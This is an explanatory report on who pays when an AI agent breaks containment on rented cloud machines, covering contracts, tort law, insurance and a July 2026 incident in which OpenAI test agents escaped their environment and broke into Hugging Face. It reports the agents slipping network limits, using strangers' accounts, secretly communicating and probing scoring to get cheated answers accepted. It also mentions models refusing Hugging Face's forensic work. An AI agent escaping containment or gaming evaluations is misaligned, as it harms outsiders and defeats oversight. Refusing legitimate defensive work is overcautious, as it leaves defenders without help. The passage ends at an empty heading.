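# Who bears the cost when an AI agent breaks containment on rented infrastructure

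## The parties, the losses and the rules that divide them

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a task by acting on computers: it creates files, runs code, uses websites or hands parts of the work to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents partly by how little human oversight they need. The companies that run agents mostly rent the computers from cloud companies. If an agent leaves the environment assigned to it and does damage, a company or a person has to pay. English law gives AI no legal personality, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, so an AI system cannot owe damages. Who pays depends on the role each party played, the kind of loss, and contracts, liability law and insurance.

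### Five roles

Suppose Larkfield, a small company that sells booking software to hotels, wants an agent to check its listings for mistakes overnight. It rents ten virtual machines (slices of a physical server that each work like a separate computer) and pays an AI company for each use of the model behind the agent. One night the agent reaches the systems of Oakes, a payments company that has never dealt with Larkfield, and damages records there. Oakes closes for two days to find out what happened. The agent also starts two hundred extra machines on Larkfield's account.

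The host is the company that rents out the machines, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Modal. Larkfield is the tenant because it rents the machines, and the operator because it started the agent and gave it its task. The developer is the AI company that trained the model. Oakes is an outsider because the agent harmed it and it has no contract with Larkfield that covers the harm.

One firm can hold several roles. OpenAI was both developer and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A cloud company that trains its own models can be both host and developer. The tenant and operator can also be different parties, for instance if Larkfield rents the machines and a contractor runs the agent on them.

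Real arrangements often involve more parties than this one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, traces a chain from model providers through the platforms that coordinate agents to the firms that build them and the customers who deploy them, with no single entity clearly responsible. Agent builders often leave some of the safety work to their users. Almost every agent in the survey relies on the GPT, Claude or Gemini family of models, so a few developers supply the models for many operators.

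### Containment, and who sets it

Containment is the set of limits on network access, permissions and computing that should keep an agent inside its assigned environment. Larkfield's agent, for example, might be allowed to read only the listings database, use at most ten machines, and contact no other company's systems. A breakout happens when the agent acts outside those limits. The agent may get past a limit that Larkfield set correctly. Or Larkfield may have set the limit wrongly or never set it, so that the agent can reach Oakes over a connection somebody left open, without defeating a safeguard. A breakout can also involve both, as when a loose setting gives the agent an opening and the agent takes a series of actions that nobody asked for.

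The cloud industry's rule for who should set such limits is called shared responsibility. The host secures the platform, and the tenant secures what it runs there. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software layer that divides a physical server into virtual machines. A tenant that rents a virtual machine looks after its operating system, applications and firewall settings. An open firewall would therefore be Larkfield's mistake, even though AWS provided the firewall, while a flaw in the layer beneath the virtual machines would fall on AWS's side. The division depends on the service. For its storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer mainly has to manage its data and the permissions to access it.

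The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends the idea to AI systems. A tenant that rents only infrastructure is responsible for nearly everything above the hardware, including the application, the guardrails, the monitoring and the prompts an agent uses to plan its work and call its tools. The host is responsible for the computing, storage and networking, and for the isolation between tenants. The model's developer remains responsible for the guardrails inside it.

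CoSAI's governing principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, but it departs from this for the agents that matter most here. When an agent acts with full or nearly full autonomy, the agent platform supplier and the application developer share accountability for its behaviour. For fully autonomous agents, CoSAI advises customers to get accountability clauses into their contracts.

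Shared responsibility divides the work of security but not the losses. CoSAI's framework sets out who is accountable and leaves liability to regulation, contracts and internal policy. It also describes what usually happens when nobody has agreed on ownership beforehand. If a chatbot leaks personal data, for example, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant, and the application team blames the model's limitations.

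### What a breakout costs

The losses differ in kind, and they start in different places.

| Loss | In the example | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bills | Two hundred extra machines run overnight | Larkfield, whose account the host charges |
| Investigation and rebuilding | Specialists trace what the agent did, and staff restore the damaged records | Oakes; also Larkfield and perhaps the host, each on its own systems |
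| Interrupted business | Oakes processes no payments for two days | Oakes, then the shops that depend on it |
| Exposed data | The agent may have copied customers' details, so Oakes has to warn them | Oakes and its customers |
| Claims by others | The shops demand compensation from Oakes, and Oakes demands it from Larkfield | Whichever firm receives the claim |
| Fines | A regulator penalises poor protection of personal data | Oakes, Larkfield or both |

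The computing bill falls first on the firm that ran the agent. Much of the remaining loss falls first on Oakes, which had no say in how Larkfield set up its agent and may not have known the agent existed. The three layers of rules determine whether those losses stay with Oakes.

### Contracts, and the firm that signed nothing

Between firms that have signed a contract, its terms are usually the starting point for dividing losses. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how English law treats harm that nobody intended an AI system to cause. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which publishes non-binding guidance on how existing law applies to new technology. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the statement treats contract as generally the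 main basis for dividing liability within an AI supply chain, and AI as posing no special difficulty for contract law. The parties may allocate risk and limit liability as they see fit, but a company of Larkfield's size will probably accept the host's standard terms as they stand.

Two kinds of contract clause mostly determine who bears the losses. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other, often to the fees paid over the past year. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from third-party claims. Suppose Larkfield paid its host $30,000 last year, the contract caps the host's liability at that sum, and Larkfield has promised to indemnify the host against claims arising from anything Larkfield runs on the machines.

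Oakes agreed to none of this, and its claim against Larkfield is not subject to the cap. In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that it "goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." Eric Baker had agreed, when he applied for a job at the restaurant chain, to take any employment dispute to arbitration. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, sued the chain in court over its treatment of Baker, and the Court allowed the agency to seek damages for him because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. The case concerned an arbitration clause, but the same reasoning applies to a cap, because a cap is a promise to accept less and Oakes never made that promise. English law has the same rule, called privity. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 in essence*, a textbook summary, states that the parties to a contract cannot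 use it to impose a burden on a third party.

The cap matters when Larkfield tries to recover money from the host. Suppose Oakes proves losses of $400,000 against Larkfield, and a fault in the host's platform contributed to the breakout. Larkfield owes Oakes the full $400,000 but can recover at most $30,000 from the host under the cap, so it bears at least $370,000. Oakes could also sue the host directly. No cap would apply to that claim, but Oakes would have to show that the host itself was at fault. Even if Oakes won, Larkfield could still end up bearing most of the loss, because the host could claim the money back from Larkfield under the indemnity, unless the indemnity excludes the host's own faults.

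However, Oakes may well rent from the same host. The cap in its contract could then limit what it can claim from the host, but would not affect its claim against Larkfield, with which it has no contract.

### Liability law

Tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful harm, lets Oakes sue a company it never dealt with. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under American law, a firm owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes limit that duty but does not create it. The position in England is similar. Where there is no contract, negligence often determines who bears the loss, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

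Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists what the claimant must prove, which is a duty, a breach of it, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. To prove the causal link, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection was direct enough for the defendant to have reasonably anticipated the injury. An employer is also liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work, so if a Larkfield engineer carelessly left the connection open, Oakes can sue Larkfield without suing the engineer.

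Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes two forms that could matter for AI. One covers sellers of defective products, and the other unusual activities that stay highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Neither fits an agent easily. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that the most common answer so far has been that software on its own is not a product.

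That leaves negligence as the most likely route, and liability then depends a good deal on what the firm could have foreseen. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* includes a hypothetical case that is close to a breakout. Researchers at an AI company have a model write a computer worm to test what it can do. The worm gets past a weakness in the company's containment and damages property on millions of machines. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company would be liable, even though nobody wanted the worm to escape, because it failed to take reasonable precautions. The UKJT went further. In a passage that Pinsent Masons quotes, it says a developer or deployer (roughly, the operator) is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on how capable and autonomous the system was,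 and on how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

The law is less settled where several agents interact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that, for such cases, the taskforce left open how a division of risk agreed in advance would fit with negligence and with liability for the acts of others.

Oakes may recover little even with a strong claim. Much of its loss is financial, including two days of revenue, specialists' fees and compensation to shops. A financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property is a pure economic loss, and the Congressional Research Service notes that American courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for it. Oakes would have a better chance of recovering its losses if a court treated its damaged records as damaged property and the lost revenue as a result of that damage.

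How much Oakes recovers also depends on what Larkfield can pay. Suppose Larkfield, which owes Oakes $400,000, has only $150,000 and no insurance. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Oakes bears the remaining $250,000 unless it can recover the money from someone else, even though no contract assigned it that loss.

### Insurance and the incentive to take care

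Insurance comes last in the sequence because it moves a loss that has already fallen on someone through a contract, a court ruling or bad luck. Larkfield might hold one policy that pays claims others make against it and another that pays its own recovery costs. Oakes might be insured against business interruption, and after paying Oakes, its insurer can often pursue Larkfield in Oakes's place. In return for the policyholder's premiums, an insurer pays only for the events the policy covers.

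Caps, indemnities and insurance policies can also affect how much care a firm takes. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies an older analysis of accidents by the economist Steven Shavell. Under that analysis, liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Where several parties can each reduce it, exempting one from liability can lead that party to invest too little in prevention.

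In the example, three firms could have made the breakout less likely or less costly. Larkfield could have set tighter limits, the host could have flagged a sudden jump from ten machines to more than two hundred, and the developer could have trained a model that keeps more reliably to its task. If the contracts leave the whole loss with Larkfield, the host and the developer have less financial reason to pay for those measures, though they would still have reputations to protect. Larkfield's own incentive also weakens once the possible damages exceed what it owns. As for developers, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI companies currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from general-purpose AI.

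## OpenAI's agents, a Modal customer and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the network limits on their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. On the way, they used several accounts belonging to strangers and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. Published reports suggest that each company paid for its own clean-up, apart from some help OpenAI chose to give.

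The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI, as both developer and operator, left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. The makers of ExploitGym had no part in running the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

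Four other parties were involved. JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own systems to give agents controlled access to software packages. Modal hosted an application for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, for a customer it has not named. "Organization 1" is OpenAI's label for a platform that stores software files, where the agents took over one user's account.

### Warning signs from May to July

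OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. Most of the dates below come from it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | An agent in a training run uses a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to look for a file |
| May 26 | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI did not intend; around this time one of its teams notices such access |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
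| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out Artifactory; OpenAI finds that they had gained administrator access and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 9 | Agents enter the Modal customer's application and the Organization 1 account |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
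| July 19–20 | A new alert starts an investigation; OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI could have stopped its tests in late May, on June 27 or on July 5, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Its explanation, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is that the people leading the July 5 response did not know that agents were passing messages to one another, or did not see why it mattered, although another team had seen agents doing this in May. The technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

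In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by May 13 and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that this probing was part of the July break-in. But if OpenAI had caught it, the company would have known two months before the break-in that its agents were testing another company's defences.

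OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Although this is OpenAI's own assessment of its new system, made after the event, it describes a precaution that the company could have taken and that might have prevented the loss. The statement is awkward for OpenAI because Hugging Face would need to show something very similar in a negligence case.

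Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. On July 17, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). Hugging Face had also done a week of emergency work without knowing which company, if any, it could ask to cover the cost.

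### JFrog, Organization 1 and Modal's customer

JFrog had sold software with undiscovered flaws. OpenAI told JFrog about the first of them on July 6 and about others later, and the two companies worked together to test the repairs. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that JFrog has confirmed it fixed the flaw the agents used to reach the internet. JFrog's known cost is its engineers' time, which OpenAI's report does not quantify. JFrog also benefited, because a criminal who found the flaws first could have used them to harm its other customers.

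The harm to Organization 1 seems to have been small. The agents used a login that somebody had already exposed online, and kept files in the account from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI found no sign of damage beyond that account, and arranged to preserve the files as evidence and remove them. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had entered four accounts on four services as part of the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read the other two. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly.

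Modal's customer lost more control. Its application ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. From July 9 the agents could run their own commands inside it, and they used it as the base for their attack on Hugging Face. Modal would normally bill the customer for the computing the agents used there, but its statement mentions neither a charge nor a refund.

Hugging Face might also bring a claim against the customer, arguing that anyone who lets strangers run code on a public server should expect one of them to attack somebody from it. The customer could fairly reply that a determined attacker could have rented a server elsewhere for a few dollars, and that OpenAI was far better placed to prevent the attack.

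### What Modal could have set by default

Modal says the agents did not breach its platform. It says they ran code only inside one customer's container (a sealed-off space for running a program) and affected no other customer. Customers can open a container to the whole internet without a login, but Modal says this is "never the default". OpenAI's report supports Modal on the first point, and Hugging Face amended its own timeline to say that the agents had not hacked Modal. Under shared responsibility, then, the opening was the customer's responsibility.

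Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, described the customer's part in two slightly different ways. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, he said that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code, and also that the customer's code had a vulnerability. Modal's written statement stresses the first description, in which the design was deliberate. The fault would lie with the customer either way, but a host can see a deliberate choice being made and question it.

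Modal's point about defaults concerns who could access the container, but the damage to Hugging Face depended on outgoing connections. OpenAI's report describes agents using the container to contact other services, forward requests and publish results. Modal's advice, which customers can ignore, is to ask for a login, admit only known addresses, treat submitted code as untrusted, and limit outgoing connections to those the application needs.

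A host could make some of that advice the default. For example, it could block outgoing connections from any application that runs strangers' code until the customer lists the destinations it needs. It could also make open access expire after a few weeks unless the customer renews it, or send an alert when a container starts behaving quite differently from usual. The agents kept using the container in this incident for about four days.

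These settings have drawbacks. A public testing service exists to run other people's code, so requiring a login might have changed the product. Listing permitted destinations is extra work for every customer, and most will never have an intruder. The agents also had another route to the internet through OpenAI's own systems, so closing this one might only have slowed them down. Limiting outgoing connections seems the most worthwhile of these settings, because a test application probably needs to contact few other services. But most of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face, which was not party to the contract between Modal and its customer and could not ask either of them to apply the limit.

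### Hugging Face's losses

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers was much narrower. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The owners of those datasets may have suffered a real loss, because some agents copied private test data into public view, and a test is worth less once its answers have leaked.

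Hugging Face's known loss was mostly the work of responding to the incident. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff worked around the clock, and the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and improved its alarms.

Hugging Face also had to rotate its credentials, which means cancelling each password or digital key that an intruder may have copied and issuing a new one. Every program that used the old key then needs the new one to keep working. The agents had obtained keys to Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face replaced the keys it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, so some of the work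 fell to people the agents may never have affected.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like hacking. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. This took hours instead of the usual days, but it depended on Hugging Face having the hardware and staff to run a large model. A smaller victim might have had to rent the hardware and hire the staff.

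Hugging Face has not published a figure for its costs. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, advises companies in this position to record staff time and outside fees from the start, and to record any losses from interrupted service separately. Separate records could matter in court if a judge treated part of Hugging Face's loss as pure economic loss.

### What the incident cost OpenAI

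Only OpenAI's investigation has a public price estimate. At a security conference in early August, OpenAI staff said they had used 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one specialised chip running for one hour) to search more than 7 billion log entries with AI. Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), an article in Fortune, estimates that this computing cost between $4 million and $15 million, and probably around $7 million, based on conversations with three experts in AI infrastructure. That range is equivalent to roughly $1.30 per GPU hour for OpenAI's older chips and $5 for its newer ones. OpenAI did not say which it had used.

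Forlini adds that OpenAI may have spent no extra money, because it could have taken the computing from its research budget. It would then have done less research. Her estimate stops three weeks before OpenAI published its report, and it leaves out staff, lawyers and CrowdStrike, the security firm OpenAI hired to check its findings. The full investigation therefore probably cost more than the computing alone.

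OpenAI also had to repair its own systems after agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on July 19. It began rebuilding the cluster, a database and storage systems. It also stopped all work on the research model that had led the break-in and delayed training its most advanced models. The delay may have cost more than everything else combined, but OpenAI has not given a figure for it.

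### The request for agent records and $100 million of computing

After meeting OpenAI executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI on July 25 to release the agents' traces, or step-by-step records of what they did, so that researchers could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences against such attacks.

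The computing in the second request would go to the wider Hugging Face community rather than compensate the company for damage, and Delangue did not tie the sum to the company's losses. The gift might cost OpenAI well under $100 million. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70% margin on the computing it sells, so if the parties valued the gift at OpenAI's selling prices, it would cost OpenAI closer to $30 million.

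OpenAI replied the same day that it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers, and it promised a technical report. It did not publicly agree to either request. On July 31 Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations". Asked about legal action, he said "We don't want to", and explained that a company of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will for it (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). By mid-September Hugging Face had agreed to be bought by the chipmaker Nvidia, which could afford a lawsuit.

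Delangue called the incident the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* treats this disagreement as deciding what OpenAI owes. On that view, an agent that escapes by itself is a problem for the whole field and could justify a large fund, whereas a configuration mistake calls for an apology. In court, a configuration mistake could easily support the stronger claim, because a plain mistake by OpenAI's engineers would be easier to prove as negligence than a failure to anticipate a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI's report describes both kinds of problem: unknown flaws in JFrog's software, a login that many agents shared, and alerts after which the tests continued or soon resumed.

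The August report met part of Delangue's first request. OpenAI published a detailed chronology and let outside researchers see many of the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

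Hugging Face had inferred from the logs it recovered that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Many agents already had the answers they needed but expected the scoring program to reject them for having cheated. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

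OpenAI set the limits of this inquiry, which excluded the incidents during training in May and the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it does not address whether OpenAI was careless, which Hugging Face would have to prove.

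As for the $100 million, the long plan of action at the end of OpenAI's report includes no fund for Hugging Face or its community. The plan covers OpenAI's own security, monitoring, training and incident response.

### What OpenAI chose to pay and what it had to pay

Most of OpenAI's known spending went on its own systems. It investigated its research environment and rebuilt its cluster without being ordered to, and nobody else was going to do that work. It also helped others voluntarily. It contributed to Hugging Face's forensic work, admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives selected defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work, and helped JFrog with the repairs. None of OpenAI's published accounts mentions a payment to Hugging Face, JFrog, Modal or Modal's customer.

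OpenAI had its own reasons to be helpful. Forlini points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it. A record of openness and cooperation could be very useful to a company in that position.

Nothing had forced OpenAI to compensate anyone by the end of July. The Next Web noted that Delangue had not sued and that no regulator had ordered OpenAI to release the records. On July 31 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing, not payment. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not have covered the internal model that OpenAI mainly blamed.

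OpenAI may nevertheless have owed Hugging Face money from the day of the break-in, because liability for negligence does not depend on a regulator's order. But unless Hugging Face sues or negotiates a settlement, it bears the loss itself, regardless of how the lawsuits that others brought later in the year turn out. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so a court might first have to decide whether the terms OpenAI accepted cover damage done by its agents.

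## What cloud contracts say about a tenant's agent

Few standard cloud contracts mention damage done by an AI agent, but most specify who is responsible for what happens under a customer's account. The AWS customer agreement (2026) makes the customer responsible for all activity under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it, except to the extent that AWS caused the activity by breaching the agreement. The clause lists "agents" alongside employees and contractors, meaning human representatives, but it still covers what an AI agent does because it applies to all activity under the account. Under this agreement, a breakout by a tenant's AI agent is therefore normally the tenant's responsibility.

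Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that use its Claude models, contain a similar rule. An operator that rents machines from AWS and a model from Anthropic has therefore accepted responsibility for the same agent under two contracts with different terms.

### The standard terms compared

AWS dated its agreement June 1, 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, detected a revision in August that mainly concerned how AWS decides which country an account belongs to. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) took effect in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and ConductAtlas' *Modal Terms of Service* showed no change as of October 21.

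| | AWS | Modal | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | June 1, 2026 | May 2026 | Undated |
| Who answers for use | Customer, for all account activity unless AWS's breach caused it | Customer, for lawful use and for its own data | Customer, for all account activity |
| Promises about the service | "As is", with reasonable measures to help secure customers' content | Works as documented, with safeguards for customers' data | "As is" |
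| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits and revenue, value of content, downtime | Indirect losses, lost profits, business interruption, replacement service | Indirect losses, lost profits, revenue and data |
| Liability cap, for both sides | 12 months' fees for the services involved | 12 months' fees under the order | 12 months' fees |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities, the customer's bills, and liability that the law does not allow a contract to limit | No listed exceptions | Indemnities |
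| Customer indemnifies supplier | Any outsider's claim about the customer's use or account | Claims about intellectual property or unlawful customer data | Claims about the customer's inputs or prohibited use |
| Supplier indemnifies customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, including over outputs |
| Suspension | Immediately on notice, including for risks to outsiders | After notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in emergencies | For attacks on its services, prohibited use and some other reasons |

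The caps are nearly identical, and ConductAtlas' *Aggregate liability cap at 12 months fees paid* lists this type of clause at 281 of the 343 platforms it follows. AWS's version counts only the fees for the services that gave rise to the liability, so a tenant that spends $300,000 a year with AWS, but only $40,000 of it on the service that failed, has a cap of $40,000.

The customer's indemnity varies much more. In AWS's contract, it covers any outsider's claim concerning the customer's use of AWS's services, and the cap does not limit it, so a tenant could owe AWS millions of dollars if an outsider sues AWS over a breakout. Modal's indemnity is narrower, and the cap limits it to a year's fees.

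If Modal breaks one of its warranties, the customer's only remedy is for Modal to promptly correct the problem. Those warranties include Modal's promise to protect customers' data, so a tenant harmed by a security failure at Modal could have no contractual right to money.

All three suppliers indemnify their customers only for intellectual property claims. AWS extends this indemnity to the output of its AI services and does not apply the damages cap to it, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*, a machine-written summary. The supplier may well pay for the lawsuit if an agent produces an advertisement that infringes somebody's copyright, but it makes no such promise if the agent deletes a stranger's database.

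Suspending an account could prevent some of these losses. AWS may suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to any third party, but the agreement does not require it to. The agreement also gives outsiders no rights outside its indemnity section, so they could not sue AWS under the contract for leaving a dangerous agent running, although they could still try a negligence claim. Anthropic does not list harm to outsiders as a separate ground for suspension, but it can suspend customers who break its usage policy, and it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes them.

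OpenAI's business terms follow much the same pattern. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, another machine-written summary, reports a liability cap of twelve months' payments, compulsory arbitration, and customer responsibility for whatever affiliates do under the customer's account. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also incorporate its usage policies, so an agent that breaks a policy can put its operator in breach of contract. OpenAI's indemnity also has gaps, such as the exclusion in its *Service Terms* of a feature that creates synthetic voices.

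### Clauses that mention AI

The AWS Responsible AI Policy (2025) makes customers and their users responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of AWS's AI services. That wording fits an agent well, but the policy applies only to AI that AWS supplies, including models made by other companies. A tenant that runs an agent on AWS machines but buys the model directly from Anthropic falls outside the policy, though the general rule on account activity still applies.

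Renting a model through AWS can add another contract. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a page of licence terms for its model-rental service, says some models come with the seller's own terms. The customer then has to check two sets of liability caps and indemnities for one model.

Most clauses on AI output are written for customers who read the output before using it. Modal makes customers solely responsible for reviewing what its own AI tools produce, and warns that the output might pose "a threat to public safety". Anthropic expects customers to evaluate outputs and to decide where human review is appropriate. Such review is practical for a draft letter, but an agent's output is often a command that a computer runs within a second. An operator that had to approve every command would lose much of the benefit of using an agent, but an operator that skips the review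 takes the risk.

OpenAI's terms now better reflect how agents work. According to ConductAtlas, a change recorded on September 30, 2026 requires people who use OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots, to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do. An operator can realistically do these things, but it cannot read every command. Users are also liable for transactions the agents make for them, and the change still leaves the loss with the user.

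In May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new AWS clause for a preview service that helps customers build agents that can pay other companies. AWS describes its role as passing messages between agents, wallet providers and sellers. For preview services generally, AWS (2026) limits its liability to what the customer paid for the preview itself over twelve months, so the limit is zero if the preview was free.

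Some hosts now have separate terms for agents. Cloudways (2026), a hosting service linked to the cloud company DigitalOcean, published terms for its managed agents in October, and these override its general terms where the two conflict. Cloudways offers two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, and describes both as independent of the company. A customer that suffers a loss because of a flaw in either program may have bought nothing from its developers, and so have no claim against them for breach of contract.

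### How shared responsibility varies with the service

Under the framework from CoSAI, the split between supplier and customer depends on how much of the system the customer buys ready-made.

| | Rented machines | Managed agent platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's examples | Models that customers run on Amazon EC2 (AWS's rented virtual machines) | LangChain Enterprise, CrewAI Enterprise | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot |
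| Supplier's part | Hardware, storage, networking, isolation between tenants | Software that coordinates agents, a catalogue of tools, ways to override an agent | The application, its safety systems, usually the model |
| Customer's part | Nearly everything above the hardware | Agents' tasks and boundaries, choice of tools, rules for overriding them | Configuration, business rules, data, staff training |
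| Who answers for the agent's planning prompts | Customer | Platform supplier | Application developer |

CoSAI also describes general AI platforms, such as Azure AI Services, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, where the supplier provides models, computing and basic guardrails, and the customer designs the application and its safety systems.

The last row of the table matters most for breakouts. Suppose an agent plans a series of steps that take it outside its assigned environment. Under CoSAI's guidance, the operator is responsible for the prompts behind that plan if it built the agent on rented machines, but the software's developer is responsible for them if the operator bought the same agent as finished software. AWS's account clause makes no such distinction, so an operator could be responsible under its contract with the host even when CoSAI assigns responsibility to the developer.

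Shared responsibility also assumes that people on the tenant's side choose the settings and know what they have rented. An agent that holds the tenant's credentials can choose the settings itself. For example, the agent at Larkfield, the hotel-software company in the earlier example, might start a new virtual machine at night, copy some records into a new storage area and connect both to another company's finished product. The division of work differs for each service. Larkfield would have to keep the virtual machine's operating system up to date, but nobody at the company would know that the machine exists.

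The host receives commands with valid credentials and can't easily tell which ones Larkfield wanted. It can see how many machines the agent starts and how quickly, but it has to guess whether two hundred of them are a mistake or a legitimately heavy workload. If the credentials are broad enough, the agent can even change the firewall or spending alerts that Larkfield set up to contain it, so Larkfield would do better to give it narrow credentials.

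AWS also requires customers to make sure that the information they submit is accurate, including in requests for higher usage limits. An agent that invented a business reason for needing more machines would put Larkfield in breach of its contract before doing any other harm.

### CoSAI's duties for autonomous agents

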